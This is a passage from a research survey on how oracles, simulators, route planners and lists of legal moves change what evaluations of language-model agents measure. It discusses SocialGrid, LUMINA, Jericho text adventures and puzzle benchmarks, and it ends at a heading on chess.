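The models did worse with the interactive board. Each position allows only two or three legal moves, but the models often went in circles. With eight disks, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time when they returned to a position they had already visited. Su and colleagues suggest that writing the whole solution in one go may let a model recall it from its training data, which is harder one move at a time. They tested only two models and ran each puzzle once, so the result is weak evidence that interactive feedback does harm, but better evidence that tracking the disks was not the models' only problem.

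The result with Python is also narrow. Song and colleagues note that the Tower of Hanoi is a common exercise for beginning programmers, so the condition may mainly test whether a model knows a standard program. Using Python also changes what makes a puzzle difficult. In Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of coloured blocks, each model's score with Python was the same at every size from 3 to 13 blocks. Size matters less than whether the program is correct, because a correct program works for any number of blocks and an incorrect one may fail even with three. No model solved the Checker Jumping puzzle at any size tested, with or without tools.

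An evaluation can test execution alone by supplying the strategy and forbidding tools. For example, *LEAD* (2026) puts the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt and asks for every move and resulting position.

The models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may manage more disks without tools. But *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found a similar limit across twelve AI systems and eight types of task. Accuracy without tools collapsed after roughly 19 to 31 steps, and handing the work to a tool was far more reliable. Step counts aren't directly comparable across puzzles, though. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved seven-disk Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves, in all five attempts without tools.

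### What a simulation tool costs

An oracle's list gives the agent only a few extra lines to read. With simulate_move, the Builder would make one call for each Director who speaks. An average of two speak per turn, so a game of 20 turns would take about 40 calls, or 80 if every first attempt fails and the Builder retries. The verifiers in Peng and colleagues' game also make more work for the agent, which has to write four candidate actions per step. But Song and colleagues found that using code tools did not necessarily lengthen the output of Qwen 3's reasoning version.

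How much a tool reveals depends on the agent as well as the tool's design. An oracle lists up to five helpful moves, whether or not the Builder could have found them. A goal-aware simulator reveals only what the Builder thinks to ask about, so a Builder that searches systematically gets more help than one that follows the rules. Two Builders with the same tool could therefore get very different scores from the same messages.

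Tools also create new ways to fail. With three blocks in Blocks World, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in four of five attempts when it solved the puzzle directly, but in only one of five when it wrote Python. Qwen 3 dropped from five successes to two. These are small samples. *The Reasoning Trap* reports that training models to reason better also makes them more likely to hallucinate tools, even when the training is on mathematics and involves no tools. Its tests cover cases where the model has no tool or only irrelevant ones, so the error rates don't carry over to a Builder with a suitable simulator. A Builder could still misread the result of a call, or simulate one move and submit another.

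All this makes it harder to tell what caused a success or a failure. If the Builder places the right block, the Director may have described it clearly, a hint may have corrected the layer, or the Builder may have tried colours until one worked. The log of calls can help distinguish these cases. If the Builder follows the prompt, its first call for each Director shows how it understood the message before the tool corrected anything. Evaluators could score those first calls separately from the final moves. An oracle's list leaves no such record, because the Builder reads the candidates and the messages together.

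## SocialGrid: a route planner that separates navigation from social judgement

In CRAFT, the oracle's list and the Directors' messages both concern the next block to place. SocialGrid tests whether agents can tell which other players are enemies, but its oracle helps them with a different skill, walking around a map. Shindo and colleagues modelled SocialGrid on Among Us, a video game in which most players are crewmates doing small jobs on a spaceship and a few are secretly impostors trying to kill them.

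### The game

A standard game has five crewmates and two impostors on a map of four rooms, each ten tiles by ten. Every crewmate has three tasks, which take 3, 8 and 13 actions once the crewmate is in front of them. An agent sees the nine-by-nine patch of tiles around it, except for what walls hide, so it sees at most about a fifth of the map. Its actions include stepping, turning, opening doors and working on a task. Impostors can also kill a crewmate directly in front of them and pretend to work.

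The players vote every 200 steps and whenever someone reports a body or presses an emergency button. Each agent rates how much it trusts every other survivor, from 0 (definitely an impostor) to 1 (definitely a crewmate), and then votes to eject someone or skips. The crewmates win by ejecting both impostors or finishing their tasks. The impostors win if time runs out or if there are at least as many of them as crewmates, which happens once three crewmates have been killed or ejected.

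Shindo and colleagues left out discussion before the vote so that a persuasive model could not make up for having noticed little. However, their appendix mentions a statement that each agent writes in its own defence before voting. If the other agents read these statements, some persuasion is still possible.

Agents vote based on what they have seen, so poor navigation would make their votes a poor test of social judgement. A crewmate that spends a hundred steps stuck at a door has little evidence to vote on, so a wrong vote is almost no evidence of poor judgement. It also leaves its tasks unfinished, so its team may lose for reasons unrelated to spotting impostors. Other agents may even mistake its pacing for an impostor's behaviour.

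### The Planning Oracle

The Planning Oracle uses A*, a standard algorithm that finds a shortest path by always extending the route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. The agent's prompt then includes the best next action and the distance to each task. There are three levels of assistance:

- **High:** the agent gets the suggested action and replies in a simple format.
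- **Mid:** the agent gets the same suggestion but has to write out structured reasoning. According to the appendix, it also gets the predicted outcomes of actions, much as a simulation tool would provide.
- **Low:** the agent gets no suggestions.

All the assisted experiments used the high level. Even at the low level, the prompt lists the legal moves.

Like CRAFT's list, the suggestion is a soft restriction that the agent can ignore. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids the navigation problem in a text-only version of Among Us. Its agents choose from a menu in which moving to an adjacent room is a single action, so they can pick a bad destination but can't get lost on the way.

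### Navigation with and without the planner

Shindo and colleagues first tested navigation alone, with seven crewmates and no impostors. They ran eight open-weight models for 20 episodes each, with and without the planner. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (2025), completed about half of its tasks without the planner and all of them with it. The other models also improved substantially, but none completed all its tasks.

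Path efficiency (optimal steps divided by steps taken) rarely exceeded 0.2 without assistance, and for most models it stayed below 0.5 with assistance. Part of this shortfall comes from how the score is calculated, so it doesn't all reflect a failure to follow simple advice. Both step counts start at the beginning of the episode for every task, so the time an agent spends on its first task also counts against its second and third.

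Suppose an agent's three tasks are each 10 steps from its starting point and 10 steps from each other. The agent follows every suggestion and does the shortest task first.

| Task | Optimal steps from the start | Steps taken since the start | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 actions | 13 | 13 | 1.00 |
| 8 actions | 18 | 31 | 0.58 |
| 13 actions | 23 | 54 | 0.43 |

The average is 0.67, and it falls to 0.56 if the agent does the tasks in the opposite order, so a score just under 0.5 is closer to perfect than it seems. In the main text, the score is also an average over completed tasks only, so an agent that walks straight to one task and never finishes another scores 1. In a separate analysis of map size, assisted models reached 0.8 to 0.9, which is hard to reconcile with the result below 0.5.

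Unfinished tasks are better evidence that models ignored the planner. The perfect follower in the example needs 54 steps, and the default time limit allows hundreds more. A model that ends with tasks unfinished has probably departed from the suggestions many times. Oracle adherence would measure this directly, but Shindo and colleagues report efficiency instead.

Newer models don't always make full use of good advice either. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six frontier models on choosing safe downloads, online purchases and code changes. Helpful suggestions from an adviser that had the correct solution raised the average solve rate by about 20 points to 91.1%. Some of the remaining failures may reflect reasonable caution, since the agents couldn't know that the adviser was honest.

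### Getting stuck

SocialGrid automatically flags common failures, such as pacing between a few tiles or opening and closing the same door. Without the planner, the smallest model, Phi-4-reasoning, stood idle on 3.2% of steps and kept trying a task without finishing it on another 3.2%. The planner cut both figures to 0.1%. GPT-OSS-120B was never stuck idle, and its failures were mostly pacing and backtracking.

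The planner did not help every model this much. For Qwen3-next-80B, the total across six types of failure fell only from 2.7% of steps to 2.2%. These six types also don't account for most of the wasted movement, since no model had flagged failures on more than about 7% of its steps, far too few to explain an efficiency below 0.2.

Shindo and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on a simplified version of SocialGrid with one agent and smaller rooms. After 2,500 updates, the model had barely improved, with or without the planner. They call the experiment a lower-bound feasibility check, but also take it as a sign that spatial reasoning is a fundamental bottleneck.

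The training run was too short to support the stronger claim. At 16 steps per update, it covered about 40,000 steps. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025), agents learning to walk to an object in a similar grid needed 120,000 frames to reach 50% success with hints and 1.08 million without them. These figures give a sense of how much practice such tasks can take, although those agents are not directly comparable to a pretrained language model.

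### The league

In the main test of social judgement, six models played each other in 952 games. One model controlled all five crewmates and another controlled both impostors, with the planner at its high level throughout. The impostors won about 93% of games. When crewmates voted to eject someone, they picked an impostor 29.9% of the time. A random choice among the six other players, two of whom are impostors, would pick one 33% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was the best at detecting impostors, at 32%, and Gemma 3 27B was the worst, at 26%.

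Shindo and colleagues conclude from this that social reasoning is a separate bottleneck, which remains even when the planner handles navigation. But they also attribute the impostors' dominance to weak navigation, saying that crewmates struggle to complete their tasks before time runs out. If that is right, the planner did not remove navigation from the test. They also acknowledge that the rules may favour impostors, for example in how soon they can kill again.

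Winning has little to do with detection. On the smaller map, GPT-OSS-120B won 19.4% of its games as crewmates, while Llama 3.1, the best detector, won 5.5%. GPT-OSS-120B was also the only model that finished all its tasks in the navigation experiment. That ability probably contributed more to its lead than its voting did.

The same gap appears in MineAmongUs, a version of the game set in Minecraft. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 192 games there with two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B. Crewmates won 105 of them, 98 by completing missions and only 7 by voting out the impostors. In a later experiment, they trained a small model on games that crewmates won. Against one of the stronger impostor models, its win rate rose from 13% to 50%, but the share of impostors it ejected stayed at 19%.

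Impostors' wins are just as ambiguous. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* describes AmongUs-X, a benchmark designed to test whether agents win at Among Us by deceiving other players or by other means.

### How the planner changes the evidence

Detection accuracy is a better measure of social judgement than winning, but the planner affects it too. For a crewmate, the planner finds routes to tasks, the emergency button and visible bodies. It does not suggest following someone suspicious or checking an empty room. A crewmate that follows every suggestion never goes looking for evidence, so the planner determines part of the social decision. If the agent instead named a destination and the oracle moved it there, the agent would choose where to look.

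The planner also helps the impostors by computing routes to the crewmates they can see. Shindo and colleagues found that this shifted the game in the impostors' favour. Faster kills can end a game after fewer votes, leaving crewmates less time to notice anything.

A route also doesn't help an agent remember what it saw on the way. The movement prompt includes the agent's last five steps, while scheduled votes are 200 steps apart. Shindo and colleagues write that agents vote based on their private observation history. If that history is as short as the one in the movement prompt, even a crewmate that reasons well may have no record of a suspicious encounter by the time it votes.

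MineAmongUs shows how much such a record can matter. Its agents choose what to do, and programs move them. By default, each agent also gets a text list of where it last detected every other player. When Ahn and colleagues limited the impostors' information to players currently in their first-person view, the impostors made no kills in ten games, down from three or more per game. With GPT-4.1-mini, nobody found a body, so there were no meetings and almost no social behaviour to evaluate.

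### Whether the votes show poor judgement

The appendix to SocialGrid sorts 64,184 crewmate votes by the reasoning behind them, using keywords.

| Basis of the vote | Share of votes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete evidence, such as a kill | 12.5% | 48.2% |
| Superficial cues, such as erratic movement | 62.8% | 43.9% |
| No evidence | 15.7% | 32.8% |
| Other | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| All votes | 100% | 40.2% |

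The overall accuracy here is 40.2%, or 43.1% in the accompanying text. Both figures are well above the 29.9% in the main results. Whether 40% is better than chance depends on when the votes took place. A random vote has a 40% chance of hitting an impostor after one crewmate has died and a 50% chance after two, but only 20% if the crewmates have ejected an impostor and lost nobody. A fair comparison would require calculating the chance separately for each vote.

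Shindo and colleagues see the reliance on superficial cues as a sign of shallow reasoning, but their voting prompt lists erratic movement and being near a body as suspicious, so the models were partly following instructions. The keywords are also crude. Those for concrete evidence include "vent", a passage impostors use in Among Us, although SocialGrid has no vent action. Even so, crewmates who cited concrete evidence were right more often than those who said they had none, which suggests that some errors come from a lack of evidence rather than poor judgement.

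The best evidence for a separate social bottleneck is that turning the planner on greatly improved navigation without improving the votes. Raising the number of rooms from 4 to 16 provides weaker evidence. Task and planning performance fell from 0.46 to 0.30 while voting accuracy stayed around 33%, but that accuracy was already at chance and had little room to fall. Even with better routes, though, the crewmates may still have lacked evidence to vote on, or a record of it.

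The trust ratings partly avoid this problem. Shindo and colleagues score them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between how strongly a crewmate suspects a player and the truth, where lower is better. With GPT-OSS-120B as the impostor, most models scored around 0.33, about what random ratings would score. A crewmate that had seen nothing and rated everyone 0.5, which the prompt defines as uncertain, would score 0.25, better than most of the models. Poor navigation can explain why a crewmate has no evidence, but not why it is confident anyway. Clever impostors could explain some of that confidence, since a crewmate that watches one pretend to work has a reason to trust it.

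The league results also come from models of 14 to 120 billion parameters that did little or no reasoning before answering. GPT-OSS-120B ran at low reasoning effort, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models had reasoning turned off. The finding that larger models were no better at detecting impostors may not hold for models that reason longer. *Who's the Impostor?* (Fu) found large differences between nine models in a word game with no map, with impostors winning between 27.8% and 69.0% of games.

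As a control, evaluators could write a program that estimates each player's role from exactly the observations a crewmate received, and have it cast that crewmate's votes. If the program also performed at chance, evaluators could learn nothing about the crewmates' judgement from their votes. If it found the impostors most of the time, the observations contained enough evidence and the models failed to use it.

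## LUMINA: supplying one skill at a time

SocialGrid's planner takes over only navigation, so it can't show how navigation compares with other skills. Rakhsha and colleagues built LUMINA to see how an agent would do if each of several skills were perfect. They supply the skills one at a time on the same tasks, using three small games in which a program can compute a best move at any moment.

### Three games

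In ListWorld, the agent must reduce a list of numbers to a shorter target list by removing the extra numbers one at a time, from left to right. It identifies each number by its position, counting from 0. In an example from Rakhsha and colleagues, the list is 9911, 1545, 5555, 2167, 9653, 3029 and the target is 1545, 2167. The agent first removes position 0, which shifts 5555 from position 2 to position 1. An agent that still goes by the original list then removes position 2, which now holds 2167. That number belongs in the target, and the agent cannot restore it.

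In TreeWorld, the agent searches a tree for a target number. It starts at the root and can ask for the children of any node it knows about. Nothing indicates which branch leads to the target, so the agent's main difficulty is remembering which nodes it has already asked about.

In GridWorld, the agent walks across a square grid to a goal. It knows the whole map from the start, including the holes. Stepping into a hole adds three moves.

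Each game limits the number of moves, and its tasks vary in length. ListWorld tasks need 2 to 20 removals, TreeWorld trees have 5 to 60 nodes, and the shortest paths in GridWorld take 1 to 60 moves.

### Three kinds of help

Before each move, an oracle can change what the agent reads in three ways:

- **Planning** adds a hint about the next step of an optimal plan, such as "you should first reach (3, 4)" in GridWorld.
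- **State tracking** adds an exact description of the current state, such as the agent's location.
- **History pruning** deletes the record of earlier moves and rewrites the task as if it began from the current state.

In the notation introduced earlier, the agent's choice depends on the task *x* and the history *h*. LUMINA replaces *h* with

*h*′ = Prune( *h* ⊕ Plan(*x*, *h*) ⊕ State(*x*, *h*) ),

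where ⊕ means adding text to the history, and each of the three functions can be on or off.

The three switches give six configurations instead of eight because pruning is possible only when state tracking is on. Without a history, the agent can't work out the current state unaided. The options for state and history are therefore no help, state tracking, or state tracking with pruning, each with or without planning.

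LUMINA's oracles do some of the agent's reasoning for it, using only information the agent also has, whereas CRAFT's oracle reveals hidden information. In TreeWorld, for example, the planning hint never reveals where the target is. It tells the agent to ask about a node it hasn't asked about yet, or to report the target if it has already found it.

### Results by task and model size

Rakhsha and colleagues mainly tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models reasoned briefly before each move, with their longer "thinking" mode turned off. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over all lengths.

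| Task and model | No help | Plan | State | State and plan | State and pruning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListWorld, 4B | 12 | 12 | 18 | 21 | 29 | 30 |
| ListWorld, 8B | 12 | 15 | 21 | 23 | 35 | 51 |
| ListWorld, 14B | 12 | 14 | 19 | 29 | 62 | 70 |
| ListWorld, 32B | 17 | 19 | 30 | 33 | 53 | 64 |
| TreeWorld, 4B | 24 | 34 | 29 | 37 | 54 | 72 |
| TreeWorld, 8B | 20 | 36 | 25 | 51 | 46 | 58 |
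| TreeWorld, 14B | 63 | 81 | 85 | 96 | 79 | 87 |
| TreeWorld, 32B | 49 | 65 | 93 | 97 | 66 | 82 |
| GridWorld, 4B | 38 | 75 | 43 | 86 | 43 | 81 |
| GridWorld, 8B | 51 | 70 | 80 | 95 | 81 | 69 |
| GridWorld, 14B | 81 | 91 | 66 | 94 | 59 | 71 |
| GridWorld, 32B | 73 | 96 | 88 | 98 | 76 | 81 |

The test sets contain 1,300 to 3,000 tasks per game, so differences of more than about four points are unlikely to be due to chance.

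Planning hints helped most consistently, raising success in 34 of the table's 36 pairs of configurations that differ only in planning. They helped most in GridWorld, where they nearly doubled the 4B model's success. In ListWorld, planning hints alone added at most 3 points, probably because there is little to plan, since the next number to remove is the first one that isn't in the target.

State tracking helped in 23 of 24 comparisons, but the gain varied widely. In TreeWorld it raised the 32B model from 49% to 93% and the 4B model only from 24% to 29%.

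The effect of pruning depended on the task. It added 9 to 43 points in ListWorld, where the history fills up with outdated positions. In GridWorld, its effect ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 1. Rakhsha and colleagues suggest that an agent finding its way benefits from knowing where it came from. In TreeWorld, pruning helped the two smaller models and hurt the two larger ones.

Rakhsha and colleagues also compare model sizes after giving larger models longer tasks, so that all sizes start from a similar success rate. Averaged over the three games, planning helps all sizes about equally, state tracking helps larger models more, and pruning helps the 4B and 8B models but hurts the 14B and 32B ones. They conclude that pruning suits small models. But in ListWorld the 14B model gained the most from pruning, so the task seems to matter at least as much as the model's size.

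Even with all three kinds of help, the models solved only 30% to 70% of ListWorld tasks. They only had to find the position of one number and write a short command, so they were either bad at this simple step or not following the hints. Rakhsha and colleagues suggest adding an oracle for following instructions, which could help distinguish between the two.

### When correct help lowers success

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 68% of ListWorld tasks without help but only 28% with the planning hint, even though the hint was correct. The hint describes the next state to reach, which here is presumably the list after the next removal. A model that has lost track of the current list may not be able to work out from this which position to remove. The other configurations fit this explanation. The hint raised GPT-4o's success from 79% to 83% when the model also received the current state,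 and from 62% to 97% when its history was pruned.

It is harder to explain why telling the 14B model its exact location in GridWorld lowered its success from 81% to 66%. According to the prompt, the model already receives its updated position after every move, so the oracle may have added little except more text. Rakhsha and colleagues found that models did worse when the example runs in their prompt didn't match the format of the feedback, and they adapted the examples to each kind of help. Both the wording and the content of an intervention can therefore change performance. Researchers could measure the effect of wording with a control message of the same length that only repeats known facts.

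### How errors compound

Rakhsha and colleagues measure step accuracy as well as task success. A step is accurate if it belongs to at least one optimal way of continuing. Step accuracy stayed above 60% even on tasks so long that the models almost never completed them.

This is because, if a task needs *n* correct steps in a row and each is independently correct with probability *p*, the chance of success is *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

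| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 5% |
| 97.5% | 88% | 60% | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 94% |

An evaluator therefore learns little about a long task by supplying a single correct step. If an oracle makes one of the 20 moves, the agent still has to get the other 19 right, and its chance of success rises only from 36% to 38%. A one-step test instead overstates the agent's ability, because an agent that passes it 95% of the time looks nearly perfect.

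Supplying a skill at every step raises success much more. Suppose planning mistakes cause half of the errors. Perfect planning then raises per-step accuracy from 95% to 97.5%, which adds 11 percentage points to the success rate on 5-step tasks, 24 on 20-step tasks and 17 on 60-step tasks. How important a skill looks therefore depends on the length of the task, which is why Rakhsha and colleagues adjusted the lengths before comparing models.

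The formula fits ListWorld best because one wrong removal there ruins the task. With all three kinds of help, the 32B model's task success rises from 17% to 64%. If the task lengths are evenly spaced and every step is equally hard, this corresponds to step accuracy rising from about 80% to 96%.

In GridWorld, an agent can recover from a wrong move by stepping back. One example allows 10 turns for a path of 5 moves. At that ratio, a path of 20 moves would get 40 turns, and an agent that errs at random on 5% of its moves would almost always arrive. So 95% step accuracy can mean 36% success in one game and nearly 100% in another. The extra turns help less if the errors aren't random, for example if the agent keeps walking into the same wall.

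### Correcting a planner's subroutines

LUMINA's oracles help during the test, whereas *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) supplies correct output beforehand for the individual steps where a model went wrong in training.

Their prompt contains the outline of a planning program. It describes each subroutine, such as one that lists the legal moves from a given cell, but leaves out the code. The model has to write what the program would output, including the result of every subroutine. An oracle then finds the first illegal move in the resulting plan. If the model walked east into a wall from cell (3,4), the oracle computes the legal moves from that cell, say north and south, and adds them to the subroutine's description as an example. The model's weights don't change, and the oracle doesn't help it during the test.

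Stopping at the first illegal move resembles how Zhang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest decisive error. Kumar and Cohen justify stopping there by pointing out that one illegal move makes every later position in the plan wrong, so later errors may only be consequences of the first.

The experiment tested DeepSeek V3 on 100 new problems in each of five domains, which were a grid with two rooms, a maze, a Sokoban map without boxes, Sokoban (in which the agent pushes a box to a target), and Blocks World. The table compares the outlined program without corrections to the same program with corrections from 60 training problems.

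| Percentage of plans, before → after | Contain an illegal move | Legal but miss the goal | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 8×8 | 60 → 11 | 7 → 0 | 33 → 89 |
| Maze, 10×10 | 80 → 60 | 4 → 19 | 16 → 21 |
| Sokoban map without boxes | 79 → 37 | 4 → 14 | 17 → 49 |
| Sokoban | 81 → 54 | 6 → 26 | 13 → 20 |
| Blocks World | 50 → 32 | 2 → 2 | 48 → 66 |

Before the corrections, nearly all failures involved an illegal move. Correcting these moves was enough to solve most problems in the two rooms. In Sokoban, 27 more plans became legal, but only 7 more reached the goal. An illegal move can hide poor strategy because the plan fails before the strategy is tested. Even when every move is legal, the model can still push a box into a corner where it gets stuck.

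In every domain except Blocks World, the oracle also corrected the first legal move that was not on an optimal path, so the gains there reflect some teaching of strategy as well as of legal moves. The 18-point gain in Blocks World is therefore the cleanest measure of the effect of correcting illegal moves.

In the maze, targeting the model's own errors made a large difference only when the prompt contained no drawing of the maze. With a drawing, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced legal plans 59% of the time when given corrections of first errors and 52% when given correct examples from random positions, a gap that could be due to chance with 100 problems. Without a drawing, the figures were 32% and 8%.

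Kumar and Cohen also gave feedback during the test. An oracle told DeepSeek V3 where its plan first went wrong, and the model could rewrite the plan once. With this feedback, only 6% of its maze plans were legal, the same as with a similar prompt and no feedback. A maze typically takes 15 to 25 moves, so a plan can still contain other mistakes after a warning about one move.

### Why separate gains do not add up

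The gain from each intervention may not measure that skill's share of the problem, because Rakhsha and colleagues caution that the interventions are not necessarily independent. Their configurations include runs with neither planning nor state tracking supplied, with each alone, and with both, so readers can see how the two interact.

In TreeWorld, planning alone added 16 points for the 32B model and state tracking alone added 44. Adding both gains to the baseline would give 109% success, but the actual figure with both was 97%. Planning added only 4 points after state tracking, partly because success can't exceed 100% and partly because the two kinds of help overlap. The planning hint tells the agent whether it has already found the target, which is information about the current state. Conversely, an accurate list of unexplored nodes makes the next step fairly obvious.

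For the 8B model, the same two interventions added 16 and 5 points separately but 31 together. The hint is to ask about a node the agent hasn't tried, and the state description shows which nodes those are, so neither is much use to a model that can't work out the other piece of information itself.

Fixing two skills together can raise success by more than the sum of the separate gains, even when the skills are unrelated. If half the errors of the agent with 95% accuracy per step come from planning and half from losing track of the state, fixing either raises success on 20 steps from 36% to 60%, a gain of 24 points. Fixing both raises it to 100%, a gain of 64 points, because any remaining source of error compounds over the whole task.

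A small gain therefore doesn't prove that a skill is unimportant. For GPT-4o in ListWorld, planning would look harmful if tested alone, yet it added 35 points once the model had the current state and a pruned history.

### Why these oracles need artificial tasks

Oracles like LUMINA's need a correct answer at every step the agent might reach, including steps after a mistake. Existing benchmarks rarely provide these answers. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that people produced most of the benchmark data, usually without marking which intermediate moves were good, and that a real task may have many equally good solutions.

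Even a simple grid has too many solutions to list by hand. If the goal is 10 cells down and 10 to the right, and there are no holes, there are 184,756 shortest paths. A program can instead calculate each cell's distance to the goal, and any move that reduces the distance by one is optimal. Nobody knows how to calculate such a distance for a half-written report or a negotiation.

Computing the best move can be hard in artificial tasks too. Kumar and Cohen gave their planning software 60 seconds to find an optimal solution to each problem, and excluded problems that took longer from their optimality statistics.

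The artificial tasks also affect which skill appears to be the bottleneck. ListWorld needs almost no planning and GridWorld has no hidden information, so their results can't show how much planning or handling hidden information matters in ordinary work. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably solve many more of these tasks without help.

Evaluators who lack an exact oracle could use a stronger language model instead. Kumar and Cohen tried this in the maze, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 correcting Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's plans were legal 35% of the time with Sonnet's corrections, 57% with corrections from an exact program, and 36% when the researchers corrupted half of the program's answers. A better model would narrow the gap, but evaluators would need some other way to check its answers before treating them as correct.

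## Lists of legal moves in text adventures and board games

LUMINA's oracles need a program that can compute a good move at every step. A program that only checks whether a game will accept a move is much easier to write, and it can produce a list of legal moves even for games nobody knows how to solve.

Text adventures, in which the player reads a description of a scene and types a command, show why an agent might need a list of legal moves. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Interactive Fiction Games* that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. Perhaps 100 million of these are grammatical, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in the current scene. An agent typing four-word commands at random would need about 2.4 billion attempts, on average, to find one that changes the scene.

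### How Jericho finds valid commands

Hausknecht and colleagues built Jericho, software that connects agents to existing text adventures such as Zork, a treasure hunt in underground ruins. Jericho can list the valid actions in a scene, meaning the commands that the game recognises and that change its state. It finds them by trial and error:

1. It saves the game.
2. It collects the objects the player might use, either from the nouns in the description or from the game's internal record of where everything is.
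3. It puts these objects into a template, such as "put _ in _", and runs the command.
4. If the internal record has changed, it adds the command to the list.
5. It restores the saved game and tries the next command.

With 200 templates and ten objects, this can take up to 20,000 trial commands for a single turn.

"Valid" is narrower than "legal" here. Zork accepts "look", but the command doesn't count as valid because it changes nothing in the game. This omission does the agent little harm because, as Osborne and colleagues note, agents can often look around without using up a turn. Jericho also occasionally omits a command because its effect doesn't appear in the internal record.

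Hausknecht and colleagues call the list of valid commands a handicap because finding those commands is one of the main difficulties of text adventures, for people as well as agents. They ask researchers to report any use of the list or of other handicaps, such as saving and reloading.

"Interactive Fiction Games: A Colossal Adventure" reports results for four agents on 32 games. An agent that picked randomly from 11 common commands earned 1.8% of the available points on average. NAIL, which follows hand-written rules and uses none of the special aids that Jericho, the game environment, offers agents, earned 4.9%. The other two agents trained on each game. TDQN, which composed its own commands from templates, earned 6.1%, and DRRN, which chose from Jericho's list of valid moves, earned 10.7%. TDQN also used the list, but only as a training signal. The two agents also differ in design, so the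 list may not explain the whole gap between them.

### Replacing the list with a language model

Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) made a more direct comparison in *Keep CALM and Explore*. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 174,000 commands that people had typed in other text adventures. The resulting model, CALM, proposes 30 commands for each scene, and a DRRN agent learns which of them earn points. The table gives average scores on 28 Jericho games.

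| Agent | Source of its commands | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DRRN | Jericho's list | 13.0% |
| KG-A2C | Its own, with Jericho's list as a guide in training | 10.8% |
| CALM with DRRN | CALM's proposals | 9.4% |
| NAIL | Hand-written rules | 5.6% |
| CALM with random choice | CALM's proposals | 1.8% |

DRRN scored 3.6 points lower on average with CALM's list than with Jericho's. Yet Yao and colleagues count 8 games on which CALM beat both agents that had used Jericho's list. They suggest that CALM leaves out valid but pointless commands that no person would type, such as "throw egg at sword", and that it sometimes finds valid commands Jericho misses. If so, CALM's list also helps with choosing a good move, because it reflects what people thought worth trying. But the score for random choice shows that the list doesn't help much by itself.

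An agent tested without a list of valid actions may still owe its skill to training with one. In *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games*, Ryu, Fang and colleagues (2023) sometimes made their agent take a random valid action during training, then tested it without a list. It averaged 33% on ten Jericho games, compared with 15% for CALM.

### Language models without a list

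*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 language models on 122 text adventures, 54 of them from Jericho. The prompt asks for one short command at a time and suggests typing "help" when stuck. In some games, "help" lists command templates, but these are the same in every scene.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on the Jericho games, 13.4 out of 100, in a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among models that did not reason at length first, with 9.5. Cui and colleagues stopped each game after 100 steps, but a player following a walkthrough would have earned 57% of the points by then. On four sets of simpler, artificial games, the best averages ranged from 82 to 100.

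These scores are close to DRRN's, although DRRN was given the list of legal moves and trained on each game. The models probably had an advantage too, since Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that their training data included walkthroughs of Zork.

A list of valid actions would have prevented some of the models' failures. Models invented commands, tried to use objects they had seen in another room, and repeated commands that had already failed. Some failed to pick up an object because they worded the command badly, then left without trying again. In one set of household games, the only error message is "Nothing happens", whether the command is badly phrased or impossible. Models playing these games often picked up the wrong object and never worked out that they had to put it down before taking another.

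Other failures would probably have remained even with a list of legal moves. Models walked in circles between rooms, and some didn't infer that they needed a light in Zork's dark passages.

Cui and colleagues leave out the list of legal moves to test whether models can discover a game's rules from its feedback, but this means a low score doesn't show whether a model was bad at finding commands or at choosing between them. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

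Researchers still disagree about how much to show the agent. *DORA Explorer* (2026) keeps the bare prompt with its hint about "help". In *Playing With AI* (2026), chatbots play Zork with either a bare prompt or one with added advice, such as a warning that going north and then south may not lead back to the same place. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) lists more than 20 command templates, such as "craft" followed by an amount and an object. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) also lists commands, but warns that the agent must infer some of their requirements from example games.

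Some evaluations give the agent a list of valid actions. In *AgentBoard* (2024), the agent can request the list with the command "check valid actions". *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the list in the prompt and forbids all other actions. Two scores on the same Jericho game can therefore come from quite different tests.

### Tic-tac-toe

Board games have far fewer possible moves, but a list can still help. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to play tic-tac-toe. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The trained model averaged 0.75 against a random opponent when the prompt listed the legal moves, and 0.45 when it was trained without the list.

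The list added no information, because the prompt already showed the board as nine digits, with 0 for an empty square. The model could find the legal moves by matching the zeros to the square numbers. Schmied and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to identify suitable moves by itself but can choose well among them once it has the list. They trained the model separately with and without the list, so the gap between the two conditions also includes any effect of the list on learning.

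A player who knows only the rules and picks empty squares at random averages about 0.30 when moving first against a random opponent. If the model always moves first, as in the paper's example, then training without the list made it only somewhat better than this player. Before training, the model averaged just 0.15, even with the list.

### Chess with and without the list

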